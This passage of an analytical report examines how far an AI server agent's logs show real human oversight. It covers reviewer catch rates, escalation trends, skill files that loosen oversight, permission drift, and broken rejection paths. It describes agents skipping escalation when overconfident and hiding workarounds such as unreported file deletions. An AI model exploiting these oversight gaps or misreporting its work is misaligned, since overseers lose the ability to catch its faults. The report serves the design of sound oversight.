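| Invented careful reviewer | 10% | 98% | 0.10% |

"Bad" covers different harms in different rows, and buying unrequested travel insurance is less serious than wiping a disk. The table also assumes that people would still catch the same share of bad proposals when only one proposal in 100 is bad, which is doubtful. Even so, none of the measured groups reduces the risk by a factor of four.

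### Why thousands of approvals don't add up

The company's 19,400 approvals are each weak evidence, and they don't add up to strong evidence that any one change is safe, because each concerns a different change. If the company's reviewers resemble Anthropic's testers and 1 per cent of proposals are dangerous, each approved change still has a 0.88 per cent chance of being dangerous, and about 170 of the approved changes in the log are dangerous.

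If several people review the *same* change independently, their chances of missing a danger multiply. About 18 independent reviewers with the testers' catch rate would together match one reviewer who catches 90 per cent. Eighteen clicks by one person would not, because whatever made him miss the danger the first time, whether habit or an uninformative prompt, is still there the eighteenth time. Hossain and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics, since treating their 80 participants' 960 decisions as independent observations would have overstated the precision of the results.

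The owner might instead pool the approvals as evidence about the agent, comparing a harmless agent with one that makes dangerous proposals 1 per cent of the time. If reviewers approve exactly 98 per cent of safe proposals and catch 13.6 per cent of dangerous ones, they will refuse about 400 of the harmless agent's 20,000 proposals and about 423 of the dangerous agent's. The company recorded 600 refusals. That number would be very unlikely with either agent, but about 50,000 times more likely with the dangerous one.

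Now suppose that reviewers approve 97 per cent of safe proposals. The same log then favours the harmless agent by about 1.5 to 1. The conclusion reverses because of one percentage point in a rate that nobody at the company has measured. A longer log would make the calculation more sensitive to that guess.

More prompts may even reduce protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64 per cent of actions let 42 per cent through, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review. The result follows from the assumed decline and uses no human data. Anthropic's fall from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with such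 a decline, but its testers were far from perfectly reliable at the start.

### When 97 per cent is the right answer

This evidence does not prove that the company's reviewers are careless. If 1 per cent of proposals are dangerous and the rest are fine, a reviewer who makes no mistakes approves 99 per cent, and one who approves only 97 per cent is refusing some safe ones. Anthropic accepts that most of its prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

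The approval rate depends strongly on what people are asked to approve. Yan's participants who decided on every action approved about 73 per cent overall, because 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the task. If only 1 per cent of the actions had done so and people had judged each kind of action as before, they would have approved about 94 per cent while still stopping six in ten of the excessive actions.

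Reviewers may also save their attention for the prompts that need it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 77 per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but 21 per cent said they approve by default, and 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were often wrong about how well they had checked.

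The most direct way for the company to find out which reading fits its reviewers is a seeded test, in which it places known bad proposals among the real ones and counts the refusals. Fifty seeds over six months would be one in every 400 proposals. If reviewers caught 45 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 78 to 97 per cent. If they caught 7, it would run from about 6 to 27 per cent. These intervals are far enough apart that even this small test would distinguish a careful team from a habituated one.

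The system must refuse to run the seeds even if the reviewer approves them. The seeds should also vary in difficulty, because the share of hidden defects that people fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' study ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task. Knowing about the test also changes behaviour. After participants saw their results halfway through the study, the share fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent, and one participant reported having begun to suspect a trap. Practice may account for some of the rise. Telling reviewers about the seeds may improve their reviewing, but a company can't assume that the measured rate will last once the seeding stops.

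The owner could also use the catch rate to judge how much the approval step helps. If 200 of the 20,000 proposals are dangerous, all 200 would run without the step. Reviewers who catch 13.6 per cent of them would let about 173 run, and reviewers who catch 90 per cent would let 20 run. The approval rate could be 97 per cent in both cases.

Time per decision is easier to collect, if the log records how long the agent waited. At the 33 seconds that Hossain and colleagues' best-informed group needed, 20,000 decisions would take about 184 hours. If the company's waiting times add up to 15 hours, or under three seconds per decision, hardly anyone can have been reading. Long waits are weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have been away. Reviewers can also make an effort and still miss the problem. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on the hidden defects they recognised and 5.8 on those they missed,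 but in 65 of the 71 cases they had made at least one check beyond the compulsory one. A more useful sign is whether reviewers take longer over deletions than over restarts.

The company can break down refusals by risk class using entries it already has. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 proposals were destructive and 19,000 were routine. Reviewers who refused 3 per cent of each would have refused 30 destructive and 570 routine proposals. Reviewers who refused 41 per cent of the destructive ones and 1 per cent of the routine ones would have refused 410 and 190. Both patterns give 600 refusals and a 97 per cent approval rate, but only the second suggests that reviewers respond to risk. Yan's participants showed a pattern like the second, approving 88 per cent of unrequested calls to the airport but only 21 per cent of unrequested public posts about the user's travels.

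Someone has to assign the risk classes, preferably before seeing which proposals people refused. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 agent actions, and their agreement was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52). The pattern of refusals also measures attention better than judgement. A reviewer who refuses every deletion would look very alert on this measure, despite blocking the good deletions along with the bad.

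## Does a falling escalation rate show that the agent has become more competent?

The server agent's log also records escalations, when the agent can't settle what to propose and stops to ask a person for a decision, information or permission. Suppose it handles 1,000 tasks a month and escalates 50 (5 per cent) in the first month and 20 (2 per cent) in the sixth. The agent may have become more competent, but it might also have become overconfident, or somebody might have given it easier work, discouraged it from asking, or left it to work around problems that it used to report.

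### Two agents with the same log

Suppose that 100 of the first month's tasks were hard, meaning beyond the agent's competence. The agent escalated 40 of them, plus 10 tasks it could have done alone, and went ahead with the other 60 hard tasks without telling anyone. In the sixth month it escalated 15 hard tasks and 5 it could have done alone. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many hard tasks there were that month, which the log doesn't record.

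| | Month one | Month six, if 30 tasks were hard | Month six, if 100 tasks were hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks escalated | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Hard tasks escalated | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| Hard tasks not escalated | 60 | 15 | 85 |
| Share of hard tasks escalated | 40% | 50% | 15% |
| Share of escalations that were needed | 80% | 75% | 75% |

If only 30 tasks were hard, the number of hard tasks that went through unflagged fell by three quarters. If 100 were still hard, that number rose by about 40 per cent. The owner can fill in the last row by asking the staff which of the agent's questions were worth their time, but the result is 75 per cent in both cases. The rows that differ cover tasks the agent didn't ask about.

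A falling escalation rate doesn't prove that the agent has improved, because fewer tasks exceed its competence if the company sends it easier ones. Suppose it always escalates 1 per cent of routine tasks and 11 per cent of complex ones. With 600 routine and 400 complex tasks, that makes 6 + 44 = 50 escalations. With 900 routine and 100 complex tasks, it makes 9 + 11 = 20. The rate falls from 5 to 2 per cent even though the agent is as likely as before to escalate each type of task.

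### Confidence, and how much of it is enough

An agent asks a person when its estimate of its own chance of being right is below the threshold it requires for acting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out where that threshold should lie. Let *p* be the agent's true chance of being right, *w* the cost of a wrong action and *l* the cost of a person's time. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*w* on average and asking costs *l*, so asking has the lower average cost when *p* is below 1 − *l*/*w*.

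If a wrong change costs $400 and a question costs $100, the agent should ask whenever it has less than a 75 per cent chance of being right. If the staff become so busy that a question costs $200, the threshold falls to 50 per cent, and the agent should ask less often even though it is no better at the work. An agent that kept the 75 per cent threshold but overestimated its chances by 25 percentage points would ask on the same occasions. The two agents would therefore have the same escalation rate, although the first has adapted sensibly to a staff shortage and the second is overconfident.

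Companies change their escalation thresholds. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company that can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation rules when staffing is tight.

To see how models differ, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight of them make yes-or-no predictions from real records, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of that kind. After making a prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. They then fitted a line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

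That accuracy was 53 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100 per cent, so on the fitted line they would still escalate most cases even if the rule were never wrong. Neither size nor model family predicted this accuracy. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini halfway through its log could therefore see escalations fall sharply for reasons unrelated to how well either model did the job.

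In 201 of 304 comparisons (66 per cent), models that got no accuracy figure escalated as if they were more accurate than they were. Competence and overconfidence can also rise together. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, predicted better when it was allowed to reason at length, but its escalation rate fell too far, and the share of cases in which it chose correctly between acting and asking stayed at 62 per cent.

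One sentence in the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, its share of right choices rose from 64.7 to 75.8 per cent. These were one-step predictions by fairly small models, so the percentages probably don't carry over to long jobs on servers, but I expect the sensitivity to wording and choice of model does.

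Staff may also get fewer questions because the agent sends some to another model instead. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), the agent refers difficult work to a stronger model when its running estimate of its own success gets too low. With this arrangement, the combined system might well be better, but the agent that does most of the work would be the same. The arrangement helps only if the agent's estimates are accurate.

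### Files that tell agents not to ask

Many agents now load "skills", reusable instruction files for a kind of task, such as publishing a new version of a program. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million English skill files from the code-sharing site GitHub. They searched for phrases such as "without asking", labelled 2,097 of the matching passages by hand, and trained a classifier to label the rest. About 88,000 files, or one in 17, contained at least one instruction that loosened human oversight.

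Among the loosening instructions in the hand-labelled sample, 33.9 per cent concerned permission settings, such as an option that answers "yes" to every prompt. Another 27.4 per cent told the agent to skip confirmation, and 16.0 per cent told it not to stop. Of all the loosening instructions, 70.1 per cent applied unconditionally, although a limit such as "only in automated tests" would have kept much of the convenience. Instructions that tightened oversight were more common than those that loosened it and appeared in 16.9 per cent of files, so a new skill can also raise an escalation rate.

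The server agent does the kind of work where loosening is most common. Among skills with similar amounts of text about oversight, Sanko and Tian found that those that run system commands, install software or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening instruction. A company that picked 20 skills at random would have about a 70 per cent chance of getting at least one that loosens oversight (1 − 0.942²⁰).

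This can happen without anyone at the company deciding on it. About 93 per cent of the edited copies left the original's oversight instructions unchanged, and the common changes came from the original authors' new releases. Some of these releases added an instruction not to announce each saved change to the code. A routine update in the fourth month could therefore lower the agent's escalation rate, and the owner would see only the lower rate.

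The study covers what the files tell agents to do, but agents may not comply. Its classifier was correct for 70 per cent of the passages it flagged as loosening, and it found 61 per cent of the passages hand-labelled as loosening. The initial phrase search probably missed more than half of all loosening instructions, so Sanko and Tian treat their counts as lower bounds. Their definition of loosening is also broad enough to include "Don't stop at the first failure", even if that instruction only makes the agent finish a set of tests before reporting.

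Staff can also discourage questions in less visible ways. Someone tired of approval prompts may tell the agent to use its own judgement, and an agent that keeps notes between sessions may keep following that instruction for months. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* also mentions an internal Anthropic study in which employees built tools to sort through competing requests from their agents. Such a tool may hold back or merge questions before anybody counts them.

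Workarounds are harder to classify. Suppose a patch fails because the disk is full. In the first month the agent asks what to do, but in the sixth it deletes some old files, installs the patch and reports success. The agent has become more competent if the files were worthless, but if they were the only record of last year's errors, it has caused a loss and hidden the problem that led to it. The log contains the deletion, but an owner who counts escalations won't look for it. Instructions can make this worse. Among the 500 most copied passages in Sanko and Tian's data, the most common kind of loosening was telling the agent to act without informing the user.

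### Fewer interventions and better results at Anthropic

Some of the best public evidence for the owner's reading comes from Claude Code use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on employees' most challenging tasks doubled.

The 39 per cent fall in interventions is encouraging because the success rate also doubled. On its own, the fall could just as well mean that employees had stopped paying attention, but inattention wouldn't normally double the success rate. In the server example, a count of failures would likewise separate the two cases, which the escalation rate can't do. If every hard task that the agent doesn't escalate goes wrong, it causes 60 failures in the first month and either 15 or 85 in the sixth.

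The outcome measure also has weaknesses. Claude judged whether its own work succeeded, so it may have missed the same mistakes that it missed while working. It also decided which tasks counted as the hardest. The success rate covers only those tasks, whereas the intervention figure is an average over all sessions. Employees may also have learned to write clearer requests, which would reduce interventions and improve results with no change in the agent. Finally, a doubling of the success rate would be much less reassuring if it went from 20 to 40 per cent than if it went from 45 to 90.

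Interventions can also become more frequent as people grow more comfortable with an agent. Claude Code users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. Yet users also let it run without approving each action more often as they gained experience, in roughly 20 per cent of sessions when new and over 40 per cent by their 750th session. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It adds that experienced users may set harder tasks, and that the default settings encourage newcomers to approve each step. Under any of these explanations, the rise from 5 to 9 per cent isn't evidence that the agent got worse.

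In 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has "some calibration" about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Asking twice as often may also not be enough. Suppose an agent would fail 2 per cent of simple tasks and 20 per cent of complex ones, and asks questions on 5 per cent of the simple tasks and 10 per cent of the complex ones. It could ask about every simple task it would fail, but at most half of the complex ones it would fail.

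Many stops have little to do with competence. According to Claude's classification, 35 per cent of Claude Code's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13 per cent to clarify a vague request, and 12 per cent to ask for passwords or other access. If the server agent had the same pattern, about 6 of its 50 escalations in the first month would have been requests for access. The company could eliminate those by giving the agent permanent credentials, which would lower its escalation rate by giving it more authority without making it more competent.

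People's reasons for interrupting were just as mixed. In 32 per cent of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19 per cent, they already had the help they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

### California's experience with self-driving cars

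California collected a similar statistic for about a decade. From 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars to report their "disengagements" every year, meaning the times a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or some other concern. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) announced the reports for the year to November 2025 and described them as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

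A hypothetical example shows why such comparisons mislead. Two companies each drive 100,000 miles, and each company's cars make 10 mistakes that would cause a crash if nobody intervened. Company A tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. They do so 200 times and prevent all 10 crashes. Company B tells its drivers to wait until they are sure they need to take over. They do so 20 times, prevent 7 crashes and are too late for the other 3. The cars are equally good and A's testing is safer, but B's disengagement rate is a tenth of A's.

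The choice of roads also affects the rate, since drivers have fewer reasons to take over on quiet streets. The reports left out simulations, private roads, testing in other states and all driving under deployment permits, so a company's figures might cover only part of its experience. The server agent's owner has the same problem if the agent works on both test and live machines and the escalation rate covers only some of them.

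The California DMV has since dropped the measure. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", because companies had to report every deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. An earlier draft, explained in the DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), still asked applicants for driverless permits to count their disengagements. Commenters then asked for a narrower measure, partly to spare companies the work of reporting routine takeovers. Companies have an interest in reporting less, but the argument about precautionary takeovers is sound regardless of who makes it.

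The new rules date from April 2026, and the California State Assembly (2026) describes them as the most significant update since the DMV first permitted driverless testing in 2018. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies that test with safety drivers must report each month every takeover made in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that keeps the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. They must report a takeover even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened without it. Companies that test without drivers must report each time a car gets stuck, how long it was stuck and how it was moved. Both must report the miles driven.

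The new count still depends partly on judgment, because a company has to decide which takeovers followed a malfunction. Hard braking leaves less room for judgment, because a sensor can establish it whatever the driver thought. As the DMV described the proposal in February 2026, a braking event counts if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

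For the server agent, comparable events would be restorations from backup, outages soon after a change, and changes that somebody reversed within a week. These depend much less on whether the agent asked or a person stepped in. Promotion rules that count human overrides have the same weakness as the old disengagement reports, because a reviewer can improve an agent's score by intervening less.

### Telling the explanations apart

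The most direct check is to audit the tasks that the agent didn't escalate. If the company examines a random 150 of the 980 from the sixth month, it should find about 2 that the agent ought to have escalated if only 30 tasks were hard, and about 13 if 100 were hard. A difference that large would rarely be hidden by chance. A similar sample from the first month would contain 9 or 10 such tasks, so the audit could show a large improvement but might need a bigger sample to show that the agent had got worse. The auditor should judge whether the agent had enough information and skill to go ahead, because a task can succeed through a lucky guess. It would also help if the auditor didn't know which month each task came from.

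To find out whether the agent or the work has changed, the company can use seeded tests, in this case tasks that the agent ought to escalate. An audit can't show this. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses tasks with known "blockers", which the agent can clear by asking a simulated colleague the right question. The colleague is a language model that gives the missing information if the question addresses a blocker and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

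An agent that asked about everything would clear every blocker, so the benchmark also penalises useless questions. *Precision* is the share of questions that address a blocker, *recall* is the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve, and the score is

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If each hard task in the server example counts as one blocker and each escalation as one question, the first month scores 0.53. The sixth month scores 0.60 if 30 tasks were hard and 0.25 if 100 were hard.

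The company's seeded tasks should depend on a fact that only a person can supply, since a better agent might solve a task that is merely difficult. For example, the company could tell the agent to delete "the former customer's database" on a copy of a server that holds the databases of two former customers. Suppose the company plants 40 such tasks each month. If the number the agent escalates fell from 16 (40 per cent) to 6 (15 per cent), that would show that the agent had become less willing to ask when it needed to.

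The company should also hold the task mix fixed. The easiest way is to sort tasks by the type of request, then apply the sixth month's escalation rate for each type to the first month's mix. In the earlier example, where the rates were 1 per cent for routine tasks and 11 per cent for complex ones, this gives 5 per cent again, so the apparent improvement disappears. A stronger test is to rerun the first month's tasks with the current agent on copies of the servers and compare both the escalations and the results.

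The likely explanations predict different combinations of results:

| Cause of the fall | Hard tasks missed, in the audit | Seeded tasks escalated | Escalations on the first month's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competent agent | Fewer | Same | Fewer |
| Easier tasks | Fewer | Same | Same |
| Overconfidence, a lower threshold or discouragement | More | Fewer | Fewer |
| Unrecorded workarounds | More, if the workarounds are unsafe | Fewer, if the agent guesses | Fewer |

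Several causes may operate at once, and the third row groups some that need different remedies. Dates can help separate them. Anthropic noticed that Claude Code's longest turns grew steadily across several model releases, and inferred that better models weren't the only cause, since it would have expected a jump at each release. If the server agent's escalations dropped from 5 to 2 per cent in the week of a skill update, the update is the first cause to check. The company can test it by restoring the old skill files, keeping the same model and running the 40 seeds again. If the agent goes back to flagging about 16 of them, the new instructions were suppressing its questions. If it still flags about 6, the company should next check the model version, the threshold settings and what the staff have been telling the agent.

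## Can logs show that an agent has more authority than its grade says?

The server agent's control category is based on a description of how people supervise it. The log can show that this description is false, which requires far less statistical analysis than estimating how often the agent fails. If the company has stated that a person completes every command, one command that ran without a person completing it disproves the statement.

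*MIL-STD-882E* allows for such a correction. It defines the category as an assignment of a function's autonomy, authority and fault tolerance "in context with its system behavior", and it requires the programme office to keep considering changes in users, interfaces and software after a system enters service.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons, proposes a more explicit rule for banks' AI agents. In one of its tiers, a person approves every material action the agent takes. An agent qualifies for this tier only if its log shows that reviewers take time over approvals, sometimes edit what the agent proposes and sometimes reject it. If the log shows reflexive acceptance instead, the agent belongs in the next, more autonomous tier, even if its approval setting is switched on.

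### Comparing the design with the record

Category 3 is based on the company's design, in which a person approves each change before it runs. Tested backups and an automatic block on destructive commands are meant to deal with whatever the person misses.

The owner can start by counting the changes that ran without a person's approval. She should take the changes from the servers' own records where possible, because an agent with administrator rights may be able to alter a log on the same machine. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, warns that accountability collapses if nobody protects the audit log from tampering. She should then check that a person approved the same command before each change ran. Suppose 1,940 of the 19,400 "accepted" changes were restarts accepted by a saved rule, because a reviewer once clicked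 "don't ask again". Those restarts are 10 per cent of all changes, but the category applies to a function. If every restart since that click has run this way, 100 per cent of restarts now run without a person's approval.

The 600 refusals need checking too, since a refusal gives no control if the action goes ahead anyway. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) replayed public workflows built with n8n, an automation tool, once with an approval and once with a rejection. In 4 of the 59 workflows they could compare (7 per cent), the action went ahead after the rejection. Three of these sent a customer a reply, queued a video or published a post without checking the reviewer's answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch but then recorded the status as "Approved". Deng and colleagues chose workflows with approval paths they could interpret, so the 7 per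 cent isn't an estimate for all such software. The company can check its own system directly by comparing all 600 refusals with what happened on the servers.

The next factor is the time available to intervene. If a reviewer must approve an action first, he has as long as the agent waits. If the action runs without approval, he has only the time between the first sign of trouble and the damage. He has no chance to stop a deletion that takes 1.2 seconds, but he may have plenty of time to interrupt a series of patches. Suppose the agent patches 40 servers one at a time, taking five minutes on each, and the first one fails as soon as it is patched. An engineer who stops the agent 15 minutes later limits the damage to four servers.

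The catch rate has to come from a seeded test. Suppose the company's reviewers refuse 13.6 per cent of the dangerous proposals, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. *MIL-STD-882E* sets no minimum catch rate, so the cut-off is a matter of judgement. But its description of category 3 assumes "adequate fault detection", and a check that misses about six faults in seven doesn't seem adequate.

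Without a seeded test, the owner has to rely on indirect signs such as approval times and refusals. Hsu and colleagues add two others, edits and whether the prompt named what the action would affect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the approval rate can be 100 per cent even though the agent would repeat a material error if it ran alone, because people correct the error before they approve. Frequent edits are therefore good evidence that the reviewer has control, but poor evidence that the agent could manage without him.

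The owner should find out which changes the company could have undone. Backups help only if they contain what the agent destroyed, and they don't help if the agent publishes a password.

### Assigning the new category

The results can differ by function, so the agent may end up with several categories. Suppose the checks come out like this:

| Function | Worst loss | Findings | Category | Index |
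|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a machine | $200,000 (Marginal) | A saved rule accepts every restart, but a standby machine takes over in time | 3 → 2 | 4 → 3 |
| Install a patch | $2 million (Critical) | Reviewers catch 13.6 per cent of bad patches, but engineers can restore the server in time | 3 → 2 | 3 → 2 |
| Delete files that no backup holds | $2 million (Critical) | Reviewers catch 13.6 per cent of bad deletions, and nothing else stops or reverses them | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 |

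All three functions now need a stricter assurance grade, though none has caused a serious loss. For patches and deletions, the company must do the same extra analysis it would have to do if it had openly removed the approval step.

Category 3 carries a lighter workload because a person is there to stop dangerous commands before they cause a mishap, and a reviewer who approves 86 per cent of those commands provides little of that protection. The company could object that a person still completes every patch command, however carelessly, and the first half of the definition, read literally, supports that objection. But if the company reclassifies wrongly, it pays for an unnecessary design analysis, whereas if it wrongly keeps category 3, nobody analyses the design of a function that can lose $2 million and runs almost unchecked.

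The company can get the less strict grade back by changing the system. *MIL-STD-882E* ranks the ways to reduce a risk from strongest to weakest: designing out the hazard, changing the design to make a mishap rarer or milder, adding engineered safeguards, adding warning devices, and using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Telling reviewers to concentrate belongs to the last and weakest group, which the standard advises against relying on alone when a mishap would be Critical or Catastrophic. If the delete command moved files to a holding area for 30 days, engineers could recover from a bad deletion. That would move deletions from category 1 to category 2 even if the reviewers never improved.

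### How authority drifts away from the default

A grade the company assigns at installation describes the settings on that day. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around AI models, describes autonomy as a setting of that software, which operators can adjust for each task and tool. Users of Claude Code adjust it a lot.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking. (A shell is a program that carries out typed commands.) About 5 per cent of users allowed any command. Another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers this practically the same as allowing any command, since a Python program can also delete files. That leaves 1 or 2 per cent with narrower rules. The share of users with a rule was growing by about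 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Sixty-two per cent of users had at some time either bypassed permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. That includes anyone who once exempted a harmless command, so a more useful figure is the share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, which was 25 per cent. An assessor who assumed that a person approves each action because that was the default would be wrong about at least a quarter of those sessions.

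Some broad permissions are deliberate. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) prints the settings file for one research project, which lets Claude Code edit any file and run any shell command without approval, except the usual download commands, and forbids its web tools. A Python script could still try to fetch a web page. The sandbox, a restricted environment that the same file switches on, determines whether the script succeeds, so an assessor has to test the sandbox as well as read the list of forbidden commands.

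The drift also grows as users gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, the share of sessions with full auto-approval roughly doubled with experience. That share can rise without any change in the agent or any decision by the people responsible for its grade.

Suppliers sometimes change the default for approving commands. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans use the automated check instead of human approval, unless the user or an administrator has fixed another setting. A company on a Team plan that had never changed the setting would have lost its human approval step that day. By Anthropic's figures, the automated check catches far more than human approval does, so the change may well have made the company safer. But any document stating that a person approves each command would have become false. The change can also narrow an agent's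 authority, because the automated check ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Those rules apply again when the user stops using the automated check.

For agents that other companies build on Claude, the evidence is less direct. In the February study's sample of API tool calls, 80 per cent appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement was found in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who grant more freedom, may set more of the complex tasks. Since Claude tended to overestimate human involvement, at least a third of the calls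 on complex tasks probably had nobody involved.

About 8,000 calls, or 0.8 per cent, appeared irreversible. A control category depends on how many of those also ran with nobody involved. If people were involved in irreversible calls as often as in others, that number would be about 2,200. Anthropic doesn't publish the overlap, and the percentages alone are consistent with any number from zero to 8,000.

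### Does watching the agent count as control?

Anthropic argues that oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. It opposes rules that require people to approve each action because it expects them to create friction without necessarily making anything safer. Its main evidence is that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often.

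The low catch rates support half of this argument, since they suggest that having a person approve every action can provide almost no protection. The interruption rate doesn't support the other half, because it includes users who stopped the agent after changing their minds, which doesn't prevent an accident.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns robots, lists five kinds of human authority: approving an action beforehand, approving only the high-risk ones, stopping the machine at any time, taking over from it, and inspecting the result afterwards. Monitoring can include stopping and taking over. Inspection afterwards may prevent the next mistake, but it gives no control over the one that has just happened. For monitoring to count as control over a function, the company's records would have to show that:

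- somebody was watching while the agent worked, or an alarm reached a person;
- the warning left enough time to respond before the damage was done;
- the order to stop halted the action, including anything already in the queue;
- people stopped the agent when the company planted a fault.

The third condition is easy to take for granted. Deng and colleagues tested what happened when a user approved a bank transfer and then withdrew the approval in a follow-up message. In all four test cases, with each of three models, the agent framework Agno made the transfer before processing the follow-up message.

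For the second, Hsu and colleagues would measure how long a person takes to acknowledge a request for help and then to gain competent control, and what the agent does meanwhile. In the patching example, the engineer might acknowledge the alarm after two minutes and need another 13 to understand the fault, while the agent patched three more servers. A log that recorded only the acknowledgement would greatly overstate how quickly he took control.

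Monitoring that meets all four conditions is real control, but it fits category 2, where there is time to detect and limit a fault, rather than category 3, where somebody must complete the command. A company may therefore have good reason to move from approving patches to monitoring them, but the agent still needs the stricter grade. Monitoring can't stop a deletion that finishes in a second. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would require fresh approval for deletions, payments, deployments, permission changes and messages to outsiders, and it rejects a single consent screen at the start as a substitute. Fresh approval is sensible if reviewers read the prompts. If they catch only one dangerous deletion in seven, the holding area protects the files better than the reviewers do.

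Good monitoring in one month is also weak evidence that people will still monitor well in the twelfth, because automation complacency may set in. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* found no study devoted to tracking how people perform alongside a working agent over a long period. Until that research exists, the company has to keep planting faults to test the people monitoring the agent.

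### Reading the code instead

The code-inspection method of Cihon and colleagues needs no operating record, so a company can use it before the agent runs on a live server. Inspectors check whether the agent may execute code, whether it runs inside a container that shields the host machine, whether its automatic replies have a limit, and when it must consult a person. Cihon and colleagues scored ten applications. Eight got the highest of three autonomy scores for the actions available to them, and seven got the highest score for operating without human input. In one, Dream Team, a component asked for human input but the components that carried out the work did not, so merely searching the code for a request for human input would have given the wrong answer.

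Inspection can find authority that the agent has never used. If the server agent holds an administrator password it hasn't needed yet, six months of logs may contain no trace of it. But inspecting the code can't show that reviewers approve in two seconds. Cihon and colleagues exclude users' competence from their method. A reviewer's saved rules may also be in a settings file that the inspector never sees.

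Researchers disagree about which kind of authority a grade should record. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that keep IT services running, rates systems by the authority they exercised during evaluation, not by what their architecture might permit. That is reasonable for comparing research systems, but a safety grade assigned this way would leave out the server agent's administrator password because the agent hasn't used it yet. It is safer to grade each function on the authority that the code and settings permit or the authority that appears in the log, whichever is greater.

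Neither a source check nor a log is certain to reveal a broken approval step. The four faulty workflows that Deng and colleagues found had all passed a check that an approval gate was present in the source. A log would have exposed the fault only after someone had rejected an action and compared the rejection with what happened next. Replaying the action once with approval and once with rejection found all four. The company can run the same test on a copy of a server by proposing a harmless restart, refusing it, and checking whether the machine restarts.

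## How much trouble-free operation supports how strong a claim?

A single log entry showing an unapproved restart can prove that the server agent has more authority than its grade assumes. Proving that the agent rarely does harm takes a long record, and the rarer the owner wants to claim the harm is, the longer the record must be.

A failure here is any change that does serious harm, such as taking down the main database. The company's log has 19,400 executed changes and no recorded failures. The true failure rate could be zero, or low enough that the company has avoided a failure by luck. The owner can calculate a failure bound, which is the highest failure rate compatible with the record at a stated level of confidence.

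### The bound for a clean record

The formula behind the audit of 200 changes works for the whole log too. If every change has the same chance *p* of failing, however the others went, *n* changes all succeed with a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5 per cent when *np* reaches 3. The bound at 95 per cent confidence is therefore

*p* = 3/*n*.

For 19,400 clean changes this gives about 1.5 failures in 10,000. The company runs 38,800 changes a year, so an agent at the bound would cause six serious failures a year, or $12 million of damage if each cost as much as the $2 million database outage. Such an agent could still have a spotless six-month record. It would average three failures in six months, but about one six-month period in 20 would pass without any.

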